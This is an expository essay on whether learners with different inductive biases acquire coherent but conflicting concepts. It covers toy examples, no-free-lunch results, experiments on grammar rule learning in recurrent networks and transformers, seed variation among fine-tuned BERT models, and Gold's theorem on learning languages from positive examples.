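# Whether models with different inductive biases learn incompatible but internally consistent concepts

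## What it means for two learned concepts to be coherent and incompatible

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data. The term comes from machine learning, but the underlying problem is older and more general, since any finite set of examples fits many rules. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies the belief that familiar patterns will continue. In practice, two learners can study the same examples, do equally well on them, and learn different rules. The difference is sometimes superficial, like that between a distance in miles and the same distance in kilometres, but sometimes the learners seem to really disagree about which things belong together. The question comes up for grammars, theories of planetary motion and image classifiers, and much of the difficulty is in telling these two kinds of difference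 apart.

Most of the learners in this literature are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection it came through, adds up the products, and passes on a result. The network's architecture is the fixed arrangement of its units and connections, along with the length of input it can take. During training, the network is given examples and its weights are adjusted until its outputs match the correct answers. The weights start at random values set by a number called the seed, which usually also sets the order of the examples. The pattern of activity that an input produces in a trained network's inner units is the network's representation of that input. A concept is a rule or internal variable that a learner uses to group inputs or compute an answer.

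Architecture and seed both affect inductive bias, and the seed can matter more than expected. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes image classifiers whose results on corrupted images could differ substantially when only the seed changed. The ordinary training task provided very little basis for choosing between these classifiers.

### Eight objects and a made-up word

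*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) explains inductive bias with an invented noun. A learner hears that a blue triangle is a "blick". If it leans towards shape, it concludes that "blick" means triangle, and if it leans towards colour, that "blick" means blue thing.

Suppose there are eight objects, one for each combination of shape (triangle or square), color (blue or red), and size (large or small). In training, the learner sees four of them and finds out that both blue triangles are blicks and both red squares are not.

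| Object (one large, one small) | Label in training | Shape learner | Colour learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue triangle | blick | blick | blick |
| Red square | not a blick | not a blick | not a blick |
| Red triangle | none | blick | not a blick |
| Blue square | none | not a blick | blick |

The two learners agree on all four objects they have seen but disagree on all four new ones. Each is internally consistent in that it applies a single rule to every object. A training set like this is ambiguous, meaning that two or more named rules fit it equally well.

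Rules other than shape and colour also fit the training examples. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label eight objects, and the examples fix four of the labels, which leaves 2⁴ = 16 possible labellings. The rule "blue or triangular" makes all the remaining objects blicks, while "blue and triangular" makes none of them blicks. Some rules are odder, such as one that classifies large objects by shape and small ones by colour.

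We can score a learner against each of the sixteen labellings. For any one unseen object, eight labellings make it a blick and eight do not, so any answer is right in exactly half of them. With four such objects, the learner averages two right out of four. This is true of the shape learner, the colour learner, and even a learner that goes against every pattern in the examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, work through a similar example with eight possible bowls of oatmeal, which vary in temperature, colour and smell. The general result goes back to David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all problems with two possible labels.

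This can sound like a proof that learning is hopeless, but the averaging does nearly all the work. To weigh the sixteen labellings equally is to assume that the seen objects carry no information about the unseen ones: however many blue triangles turn out to be blicks, the next object remains a fifty-fifty guess. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified this assumption, and that the burden of justifying it lies with Wolpert. (Wolpert himself disclaimed any view that all algorithms do equally well in practice.)

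There is also direct evidence that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible labellings. Goldblum and colleagues measure this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. Random data almost never have a short program; at most about one random string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Using trained networks as compressors, they found that the labels compress well in both tables of figures and standard collections of small photographs. For the photographs, they could reject with extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were random. They also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns even before training, which would help explain why one kind of network does well on many unrelated problems.

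A weaker claim still holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that any learner working from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If "blick" means blue, the shape learner gets all four unseen objects wrong and the colour learner gets all four right, and this comparison involves no averaging. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) states the positive counterpart, that under symmetric measures of error, a learner generalizes to the extent that its bias matches the problems that actually occur.

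A general preference for simplicity does not help the blick learner choose, though, because "triangle" and "blue" are each one feature long. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. Suppose a language had the word "glim" for large triangles and small blue things, and "dorp" for large blue things and small triangles. Together with size, these two words describe all eight objects completely. In that language, the odd rule from above, shape for large things and colour for small ones, is just "glim", while "triangle" has to be defined as glim if large and dorp if small. A textbook section titled *Limitations* makes the same point with a different recoding of three yes-or-no features, and adds that this need not be alarming, since language has evolved to be useful. Still, whether a learner "applies one rule" is always relative to some vocabulary. Experimenters mostly deal with this by naming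 the competing rules beforehand and checking which of them, if any, a learner follows.

### Four ways in which two learners can differ

People use "incompatible" loosely for several kinds of difference between networks, and the word fits only some of them. Two networks that have learned about blicks may differ only in the coordinates of their representations. They may give the same answers everywhere but compute them differently. They may agree on the training data but disagree on other inputs. Or one of them may follow no single rule.

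Start with coordinates. Write +1 for a triangle and −1 for a square, +1 for blue and −1 for red. One network has two inner units that carry shape and colour, so a red triangle produces (1, −1), and it reads its answer off the shape unit. Another network's units carry the sum and the difference of the same two numbers, so the red triangle produces (0, 2), and it answers with half the total of its units, which is again 1. The inner activity looks quite different, and yet the two networks hold the same information and give the same answer for every object. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, set out the general case for a network with two layers of weights and no other processing, which computes

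ŷ = W₂W₁x

from an input x. Multiply W₁ by any invertible matrix Q and multiply W₂ by its inverse, and the network becomes W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x. The two new factors cancel, so the output does not change, while the representation W₁x has become QW₁x. The test for this situation is to fit a linear map from one network's activity to the other's, and another map back, and to check both on inputs that played no part in the fitting. If both maps work, there is one concept in two notations and nothing to reconcile.

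Sometimes the answers match on every input, but no such pair of maps exists. Suppose two shape learners give identical answers on all eight objects, but one also encodes size, which it never uses. A linear map can turn the fuller representation into the barer one, but no linear map can do the reverse. A linear probe, which is a linear regression or classifier fitted to a network's activity to test whether some quantity can be read from it, would find size in one network and not in the other. Representations can vary greatly without affecting accuracy. For a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues chose weights that made the inner representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy. This freedom mostly disappears if the weights must be the smallest that solve the task, because the training data then fix how similar the network's representations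 of any two items are. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that similar representations guarantee similar performance on every task derived from the input, but similar performance on one task does not guarantee similar representations, because each network may discard different irrelevant details.

Two such networks are incompatible in the sense that no simple map translates each into the other, but they do not contradict each other, at least on the inputs considered. They may still disagree on other inputs. For example, a learner that counts corners and one that checks whether the top is narrower than the base agree about every triangle and square, but they disagree about a trapezoid that narrows toward the top.

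Probes can detect information that a network doesn't use. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear classifiers to the internal activity of untrained image networks. In one network, the classifier recovered an object's colour perfectly. In another experiment, using pictures of large letters made out of small ones, the classifier identified either letter more than 60% of the time, where chance is about 4%. So a successful probe for shape is poor evidence that a network uses shape to classify images.

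The shape learner and the colour learner, by contrast, conflict in the full sense because they give opposite answers about real objects. Experimenters can find this kind of conflict with an out-of-distribution test. They test the models on inputs of a kind absent from training, chosen because the competing rules disagree on them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a small example. The training pictures always showed stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on similar pictures, and only pictures with the shapes in other positions revealed that it had learned location rather than shape.

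A score of zero on such a test is as informative as a perfect score. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), networks classified strings of brackets and could have followed either a nesting rule, which requires the brackets to nest properly, or a counting rule, which requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test strings had equal numbers but were improperly nested, so a network that accepted all of them scored 0% by the nesting rule but had applied the counting rule every time.

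People and standard networks seem to answer the blick question differently. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) recount in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* the well-established finding that people tend to extend new names by shape. When Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks on pictures in which shape and colour predicted the label equally well, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from the trained networks, and shape much less accurately. This is probe evidence, so it has the weakness just described. But *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks' answers directly, on pictures where the cues indicated different labels, and there too the networks strongly favoured colour.

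The linear map can miss this sort of conflict. A map fitted on the four training objects translates one learner perfectly into the other, because the shape number and the colour number are equal on those objects, but the two numbers have opposite signs on the four unseen objects. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that this happens in practice. They trained one network to recognize handwritten digits by shape and another to recognize only background colour, then joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network with a trainable linear layer. On pictures in which each digit always had its own colour, the hybrid did better than the digit network alone. They could even replace the colour network's activity with clusters of random noise and still join it successfully to the digit network.

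To remedy this, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose fitting the joining layer on artificial inputs that the front network represents identically to ordinary ones. They report that, with this change, joined networks that rely on different cues look less misleadingly similar. The reasoning behind the method also applies to blicks. A pure colour learner represents a blue triangle and a blue square identically, but a shape learner does not, so no map can turn the colour learner's single representation into the shape learner's two.

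Some learners follow no single rule. A network that judged large objects by shape and small ones by colour would get exactly half of the unseen objects right by either standard, and so, on average, would one that guessed. To interpret an overall score near 50%, the experimenter therefore has to break it down by type of object and repeat the test at several points in training. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, repeated their tests during training for networks learning English grammar. All the networks were perfect on familiar kinds of sentence, but on unfamiliar ones some settled at 0% or 100% while others swung between two rules for as long as training lasted. Two learners may well disagree when one of them is in this state, but their concepts are not incompatible, because one learner has no stable concept for the other to contradict.

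A learner can also lack a rule in a less obvious way, by deciding according to overall resemblance to remembered examples. A test from Dasgupta and colleagues adapts easily to the blick example. The learner is also told that red triangles are not blicks, and must then classify a blue square. Colour is now the only single feature that fits, so a learner that follows a rule answers "blick". A learner that goes by resemblance stays undecided, because the blue square shares its colour with the blicks and its shape with the red squares, and shares neither with the red triangles. Dasgupta and colleagues found that standard neural networks lean towards resemblance, so a network that sorts every training object correctly may not have a blick rule.

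## Two grammar rules from one set of English questions

English yes-or-no questions are an example of the blick problem in real grammar. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into "Does the zebra chuckle?", a speaker moves the helping verb, or auxiliary, to the front. If a sentence has two auxiliaries, the speaker has to choose which one to move. A learner could always move the first auxiliary in the sentence ("move-first") or always move the auxiliary of the main clause ("move-main"). Linguists call move-first a linear rule, because it depends only on word order, and move-main a hierarchical rule, because it depends on how words group into phrases and clauses.

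| Statement | Move-first | Move-main |
|---|---|---|
| The newts do see my yak who does fly. | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? | Do the newts see my yak who does fly? |
| Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle. | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

The rules agree about the newts and disagree about the zebras, where move-main gives the correct English. (Noam Chomsky used sentences like the second to argue that children are born with a bias towards hierarchical rules.)

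McCoy and colleagues, who gave the blick example, built an ambiguous training set from a small artificial grammar of English with 75 words. Each input ended in a marker for whether the network should copy the statement or turn it into a question. The two rules agreed on every question example in training. Sentences with a relative clause attached to the subject, like the one about the zebras, appeared in training only as statements to copy. In the out-of-distribution test, the network had to turn sentences of this kind into questions.

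The researchers scored only the first word of each answer. The test left out sentences whose two auxiliaries were the same, so the first word shows which auxiliary the network moved. Most networks began their answers with one of the two auxiliaries over 98% of the time, so a score near zero means a network consistently used move-first. Most networks rarely got the whole question right by either rule, because they cut sentences short or confused similar words. In these experiments, a network follows a rule if it uses that rule to choose which auxiliary to move.

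### Recurrent networks and parse trees

The first networks in this line of work were recurrent, meaning that they read a sentence one word at a time and update a running summary, called the hidden state, after each word. McCoy and colleagues paired a network that read the statement with another that wrote the output. They tried three designs for the unit that updates the hidden state: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each design with location-based attention, content-based attention and no attention. Attention lets the writing network look back at the reading network's earlier states. Content-based attention uses the contents of those states to choose where to look, and location-based attention does not.

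They trained 100 copies of each combination from different seeds. The table gives the median share of test questions that began with the main clause's auxiliary.

| | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

GRUs and location-based attention have no obvious connection to English grammar, and engineers often treat GRUs and LSTMs as interchangeable. The effects also aren't additive, since switching from location-based to content-based attention moved SRNs towards move-main but moved GRUs away from it.

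McCoy and colleagues suspected that GRUs and LSTMs differed because a GRU squashes the numbers in its hidden state into the range from −1 to 1, while part of an LSTM's state can grow without limit. An unbounded number can work as a counter, and a network that counts words can track their positions, which a linear rule needs. To test this, they added squashing to the LSTM and removed it from the GRU, using location-based attention in both. The LSTM's median rose from 0.05 to 0.43 and the GRU's fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Squashing therefore explains part of the difference, but the GRU still scored well above the LSTM when both had squashing and when neither did.

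The LSTM scores are close enough to zero to fit move-first. The higher scores in the table aren't evidence of a hierarchical rule, because a network that scores 0.64 or 0.78 is applying neither rule consistently. Scores also varied widely between seeds. SRNs with content-based attention ranged from 0.17 to 0.90, although they all had the same architecture and training examples.

In a second task, the networks had to put past-tense sentences into the present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" becomes "my zebra by the yaks swims" if the verb agrees with its subject, and "my zebra by the yaks swim" if it agrees with the nearest noun. The training examples again fitted both rules. Every recurrent network that read plain strings of words and passed the ordinary test followed the nearest noun, with median scores for subject agreement between 0 and 0.04. This included the GRUs and SRNs that had leaned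 towards move-main. Whatever led them to the main auxiliary was specific to questions, and they had no general concept of a subject or a main clause that they could apply to both tasks.

Training on both tasks at once did little to transfer the hierarchical rule from one to the other. When McCoy and colleagues gave a GRU clear evidence for the hierarchical rule in the tense task and left the questions ambiguous, its score on questions rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. When they swapped the roles of the two tasks, they got one large improvement but traced it to agreement patterns that happened to appear in the question data.

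Only one design behaved hierarchically on both tasks. The researchers gave it the correct parse tree for each sentence, a diagram of how the words group into phrases, and its reading and writing networks both combined words in the order set by that tree. Its median scores were 0.99 for questions and 0.94 for tense. The same design with wrong trees, which always branched to the right, scored 0.05 and 0.07. Marking the correct phrases with brackets in the text helped an ordinary GRU much less, and it scored 0.35 on questions and 0.00 on tense. An LSTM variant designed to build its own trees scored 0.05 on both tasks.

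The tree-based networks reached 100% first-word accuracy when trained on examples that fitted only move-first, a linear rule. Ordinary GRUs did just as well on examples that fitted only move-main. Either design can represent either rule, so inductive bias determined which rule each one learned from the ambiguous data.

### The dispute over transformers

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. In a transformer, each word's representation draws directly on those of other words through layers of attention, with no running summary. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small transformers on the question task from ten seeds. The median score for choosing the main auxiliary was 0.03%, lower than for any of the recurrent networks they tried, and it barely varied between seeds.

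They also tested two new tasks in which the linear rule changes the meaning of the sentence. One was to negate sentences such as "Because the cat will swim the bird will sing". The correct negative ends in "the bird will not sing", but the linear rule puts "not" before the first verb, which gives "the cat will not swim". All their networks, recurrent or not, overwhelmingly followed the linear rule. The other task was to identify who "himself" is in sentences such as "The boy by the king sees himself". Transformers and GRUs mostly chose the king. LSTMs without attention chose the right noun in a median of 65.8% of cases, although the same design had consistently followed the linear rule on questions in the earlier experiments. It seems that an architecture can favor the linear rule in one part of grammar and the correct rule in another.

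Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, replied that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Researchers usually stop once accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence levels off, but Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, with ten seeds at each of five depths. At the best depth, average accuracy on the test questions rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to just under 90%, and accuracy on tense rose from under 50% to just under 80%. They call this structural grokking, after the earlier finding that networks sometimes master a task long after fitting its training examples. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in very shallow or very deep networks.

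They also measured how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree, and found the closest resemblance at the network depths that generalized best. But even the networks that failed the test grouped words internally in ways close to the correct parse, which is another case of a network containing information that it doesn't use for its answers.

The training objective mattered as well as the length of training. Petty and Frank trained transformers to produce an output from a given input, and graded them on the output alone. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which learn to predict each next word, including the words of the original statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling did well on all five tasks. On English questions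 it averaged about 75%, and some seeds reached 100%. The objective that Petty and Frank had used still failed on questions after 300,000 steps, and changing the size and depth of the network didn't fix this.

The next-best model also generated its output word by word, but it was trained to predict only the question, not the statement. With twelve layers it averaged 60%, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. Ahuja and colleagues then tested recurrent networks and found that GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as language models. The table above therefore shows results for GRUs and LSTMs trained in one particular way, and is weaker evidence about the architectures themselves than it first seemed.

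Why would predicting the whole sentence favour the hierarchical rule? Move-first looks simpler if the only job is to choose one auxiliary. A language model has to account for every word, though, and Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical grammar does this more economically. They tested the idea on a simplified version of the tense task by writing out a grammar of each kind and comparing them with Bayes' rule:

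p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G)

Here G is a grammar and D is the set of sentence patterns in the training data. The prior, p(G), is lower for grammars that need more symbols and rules, and the likelihood, p(D | G), is higher for grammars that fit the data better. A grammar's total score is the sum of its log prior (simplicity) and log likelihood (fit). For a set of 120 patterns, the hierarchical grammar scored −367 for simplicity and −639 for fit, a total of −1006. The linear grammar fit slightly better, at −616, but it needed 63 rules, compared with 38 for the hierarchical grammar. Its simplicity score was therefore lower, at −619, and its total was −1235. Transformers trained on sentences with these patterns generalized hierarchically.

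With only 12 patterns, a very crude third grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other, beat both. Transformers trained on those patterns showed no preference between the linear and hierarchical rules. The match is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets and a handful of grammars. Qin and colleagues object that the account doesn't explain why networks follow the linear rule first and switch later, or why results differ between random seeds.

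Some of this may come from the two rules competing inside a single network. Ahuja and colleagues took a language model partway through training, when it scored 30% on the test questions, and looked for parts of it that followed one rule. They switched off some of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention in each layer, without changing any weights. One selection of heads left a network that scored 100% on the test, and another left a network that scored 0% but still did perfectly on familiar sentences. The same procedure found neither kind of network inside untrained models.

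The researchers could find the linear part from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical part from about step 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. The linear part remained after the full network had shifted towards move-main. When they added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a linear part. The results were less clear for networks with a single attention head per layer, which averaged about 70% on the test, though on average the search found neither rule in them.

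### Runs that settle on one rule

Qin and colleagues trained the same kind of language model from 50 seeds for each version of the data. They kept the question examples the same and varied the statements that the models had to copy. The important statements were centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the extra clause comes at the end.

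On the test, networks that had copied only centre-embedded statements strongly favoured move-main. Without centre-embedded statements to copy, none of the 50 seeds learned it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the demands of predicting the next word. In a right-branching sentence, each verb closely follows its subject, so a network can rely on nearby words. A centre-embedded clause separates the main subject from its verb by a varying distance, so the network has to keep track of which verb belongs to which subject, and learning to do this while copying statements can determine how it forms questions.

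They then mixed the two kinds of statement in different proportions and measured how much each run's test accuracy moved about during training. Their measure, total variation, is the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next, with checkpoints 2,000 steps apart:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Acc_t − Acc_{t−1}|

Acc_t is the accuracy at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run with constant accuracy has a total variation of 0, and one that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of 0.6.

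In all five mixtures, stable runs ended at 0% or 100%, and unstable runs ended in between. Generally, the more a run had swung, the less consistently it applied either rule. The proportions of the mixture affected how many runs settled and which rule they settled on. Some mixtures, such as one with 10% right-branching statements, produced stable runs at both 0% and 100%, even though the networks had learned from the same sentences and differed only in their seeds. The tense task gave a similar pattern.

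I am not aware of a clearer case of coherent and incompatible concepts in this literature.

Each run applies one rule to every test sentence and keeps doing so as training continues. Given the same statement, a run at 0% and a run at 100% produce different questions, so no translation between their internal activity could make them agree. The researchers had also named both rules in advance.

Some stable runs followed neither rule. This happened when the statements to copy came in fewer than five grammatical patterns. With a single pattern, networks used move-main on test sentences that resembled it but fell to about 25% on very different ones, the rate expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries. Training was unstable between about 5 and 20 patterns, and from about 50 patterns runs reliably settled on a rule.

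Something similar happened at the linear end. When 1% of the copied statements were centre-embedded and the rest right-branching, networks reliably learned move-first. When Qin and colleagues removed that 1%, accuracy went to about 25% and the networks followed neither rule. Perhaps networks don't extend any rule to a construction unless it appears at least occasionally in their training data.

The size of the network also affects whether it settles on one rule. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained networks from 80 random seeds at each of several depths, using data in which 90% of the examples encouraged the hierarchical rule. The three-layer networks clustered around 70%, and few reached 100%. Most of the six-layer networks reached 100%, but some went to 0%. The larger networks were individually more consistent but disagreed with one another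 more sharply. Even when all of the examples encouraged the hierarchical rule, some seeds learned the linear rule.

Scores of 0% and 100% can exaggerate a small difference. If networks always output the likelier of two words, one that gives the correct auxiliary a probability of 51% on every sentence scores 100%, and one that gives it 49% scores 0%. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues also measured the negative logarithm of the probability that each network assigned to the correct answer. The two hypothetical networks would score 0.67 and 0.71 on this measure. The real networks still fell into separate groups, and a statistical test confirmed the split.

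A perfect score doesn't fully establish which rule a network has learned. Sentences in this grammar contain at most one relative clause, so a network could get every test question right by moving the second auxiliary whenever "who" or "that" comes before the first one, and moving the first auxiliary otherwise. This rule ignores phrases, and it would fail only on sentences that the grammar never produces, such as those with two relative clauses on the subject. It is a plausible alternative, since *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) summarizes several studies as finding that transformers tend towards either linear rules or rules based on counting. The 0% and 100% runs conflict either way, but calling the 100% runs "hierarchical" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

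The experiments show that the same data and architecture can produce two coherent, conflicting rules, but not how often this happens outside a toy grammar. The vocabulary is tiny, the researchers removed every example that would have distinguished the two rules, and Qin and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks. Seeds also fall into separate groups in other experiments, but these groups need not represent rival concepts. Zhao and colleagues reset the last layers of a small pretrained language model 80 times and retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. At one mixture the results split into two groups, but the lower-scoring group had just failed to answer in the required format.

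### One hundred copies of BERT

Ordinary English text provides a better comparison. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned, or further trained, 100 copies of BERT, a transformer that Google had already trained on a large body of text. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started with the same BERT weights. They differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added output layer.

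On the standard benchmark for this task, MNLI, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two of them gave the same answer on 93.1% of the examples. This closeness was probably not a fluke of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the same size of BERT on a different task. Their error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which fell to an estimated 0.21 points after correcting for chance in which examples were in the test. For a larger BERT, the corrected figure was still 2.08 points, so seeds can matter more than this even on familiar data.

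The HANS test gave a very different result. It contains sentence pairs on which a network fails if it assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made only from its words. Such a network wrongly answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". Guessing would score 50%. On pairs like this one, where the subject and object trade places, the 100 networks scored from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On pairs containing a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", they scored from 4% to 76%.

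These networks disagree, but they don't split into two groups as the stable runs on the question task did. A network that scores 0% on the swapped pairs behaves exactly as the shortcut predicts. One that scores 66% still accepts about a third of them, so it isn't consistently applying the opposite rule. All 100 networks did worse on passive sentences. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", yet no network got more than 4% of such pairs right. The networks range from following the shortcut almost consistently to partly departing from it, and none consistently identified who did what to whom.

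McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training can end at many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, and that chance determines which set a run reaches. Stronger inductive biases or training data that covers more kinds of sentence might narrow the possibilities. Their runs all began from the same pretrained BERT weights, so they expected more variation if the pretraining were repeated too.

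*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) separates the 100 networks into a group that had some success with syntax and a group that treated sentences much like unordered bags of words. It also reports a 2022 finding by Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues that the two groups' weights lie in separate basins, which are regions of low training error with higher error between them. That suggests a sharper division than the gradual range of HANS scores does. But networks in the same basin don't necessarily share a rule, and those in the more successful group still failed on nearly every passive sentence.

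## Gold's theorem and what makes a learned grammar correct

The networks that learned to form questions split between two coherent rules, and the experimenters could call one wrong because they knew English. In 1967, E. Mark Gold defined, in general terms, what it means for a learner to get a language right. Someone picks a target language and shows the learner sentences from it, and the learner is right if it identifies that language.

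Gold treated a language as a set of strings. The learner sees an endless sequence that contains every sentence of the target language and nothing else, in any order and with any amount of repetition. After each sentence, it guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, it always guesses the target, though it doesn't have to know that it has reached that point. To identify a class of languages, one learner must do this for every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences. Asking whether a single language is learnable makes little sense because, as Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, a learner that always guesses that language succeeds without looking at any data.

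The networks never saw a training example that distinguished between their two rules. Gold's learner eventually would, because its input includes every sentence of the target language. A learner that moved the first auxiliary would at some point hear "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" and have to give up its rule. Gold found a different difficulty, which remains even when the learner receives every sentence.

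### Strings of a's

Suppose the alphabet has one letter, a. The target is either some finite set of strings, such as {a, aaa}, or the infinite set of all strings of a's. A cautious learner always guesses exactly the set of strings it has seen, while a bold learner always guesses the infinite set.

| Target | Cautious learner | Bold learner |
|---|---|---|
| {a, aaa} | right once both strings have appeared | wrong forever |
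| All strings of a's | wrong at every step | right from the first step |

Both guesses fit every sample but classify some strings differently. After "a" and "aaa", the bold learner accepts "aa" and the cautious one rejects it. If the target is {a, aaa}, no further example can correct the bold learner, because every string in the target already belongs to its guess. If the target is the infinite set, new examples keep forcing the cautious learner to replace one finite guess with another.

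No learner can combine the two policies. Suppose a learner identifies every finite set. We can then build a sequence of examples from the infinite set on which it never settles on a guess. We first show it "a" over and over. Continued forever, this would be a complete presentation of {a}, so the learner must eventually guess {a}. When it does, we switch to repeating "aa". The sequence so far, followed by "aa" forever, would be a complete presentation of {a, aa}, so the learner must eventually guess {a, aa}. We then switch to "aaa", and so on.

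The resulting sequence contains every string of a's and nothing else, so it is a valid presentation of the infinite set. But the learner guesses {a}, later {a, aa}, later {a, aa, aaa}, and so on forever, so it never settles on the infinite set. A learner could avoid this by never guessing one of the finite sets, such as {a, aa}. But then we keep repeating "aa", and the learner fails to learn that finite set.

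The proof assumes nothing about the learner's memory, computing power or strategy. It requires only that the class of languages have what Johnson calls the Gold Property, meaning that it contains an infinite chain of languages, each contained in the next, plus one more language made up of all their sentences. The complexity of the individual languages makes no difference, although several cognitive scientists have written as if it did. An infinite class of languages that share no sentences is easy to learn, because the first sentence belongs to only one of them. The usual families of formal languages, such as the regular and context-free languages, have the Gold Property, so no learner can identify all of their members from valid sentences alone.

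The result changes if the learner also gets information about invalid strings. Suppose a teacher eventually labels every string of a's as valid or invalid. The learner can guess the infinite set until it sees an invalid string, and after that guess exactly the valid strings it has seen so far. This works for every target in the example. Gold showed that with such labels a learner can identify much larger classes, including all the context-free languages.

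### Restrictions that make a class learnable

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which classes a learner can identify from valid sentences. Each language L in the class needs a tell-tale, which is a finite set T of its own sentences such that

there is no L′ in the class with T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

In words, no other language in the class both contains the tell-tale T and fits entirely inside L. Once all of T has appeared, a learner can guess L without getting stuck on a wrong answer. If the target is a different language, it can't fit inside L, so it must contain a sentence that L lacks. The learner will eventually see that sentence and can then reject L.

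In the example, each finite set is its own tell-tale. The infinite set has none, because any finite set of its strings is also a language in the class. If the finite languages could have at most ten strings, any eleven strings from the infinite set would form a tell-tale for it. A learner would then end up right on every target by guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen until eleven different ones have appeared, and guessing the infinite set from then on.

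A similar learner works for any class of languages that can be listed, provided every language on the list has a tell-tale. The learner guesses the first language that contains every sentence seen so far and whose tell-tale has fully appeared. If a wrong language listed before the target lacks one of the target's sentences, that sentence eventually rules it out. Otherwise the wrong language properly contains the target, so part of its tell-tale lies outside the target and never appears. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) covers this general case, in which the learner need not be computable. For computable learners, Angluin also required a procedure that lists the tell-tales.

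Under the subset principle, a related rule in linguistics, a learner guesses the smaller of two languages when both fit the evidence and one lies inside the other. The reason is that a new sentence can show that a guess is too small, but no valid sentence can show that it is too large. The cautious learner follows this principle perfectly and still fails on the infinite set, because some smaller, finite language always fits the evidence. The principle succeeds in the restricted class because every language there has either at most ten strings or infinitely many. That class still contains infinitely many languages. It is learnable because of how they are nested, and reducing their number would not have been enough.

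### From the theorem to innate grammar

Gold's theorem became well known in cognitive science largely because it seemed to support the idea that grammar is innate. The argument is that children learn their language from valid sentences, with little or no information about which strings are invalid. By Gold's theorem, they couldn't do this if they considered every possible language, so something must restrict their hypotheses. This restriction is complicated and children need it early in life, so it is probably innate knowledge of grammar.

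The theorem does support one step of this argument. Some restriction is necessary, because a learner given only valid sentences can identify every language in a class only if each has a tell-tale. But Johnson notes that Gold's model doesn't include innateness. The restriction needn't be about language either. The learner that waits for eleven strings relies on counting, and the same policy would work for sets of pebbles. The cautious learner has no list of permitted grammars, and its preference for small guesses alone makes it succeed on every finite language and fail on every infinite one.

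Johnson argues that the theorem still applies to learners with general preferences among hypotheses. This is a reply to some opponents of innate grammar, who suggested that children prefer simple hypotheses or disfavor those that predict sentences they never hear. Such preferences may determine which languages a learner can identify, but none lets it identify every language in a class with the Gold Property.

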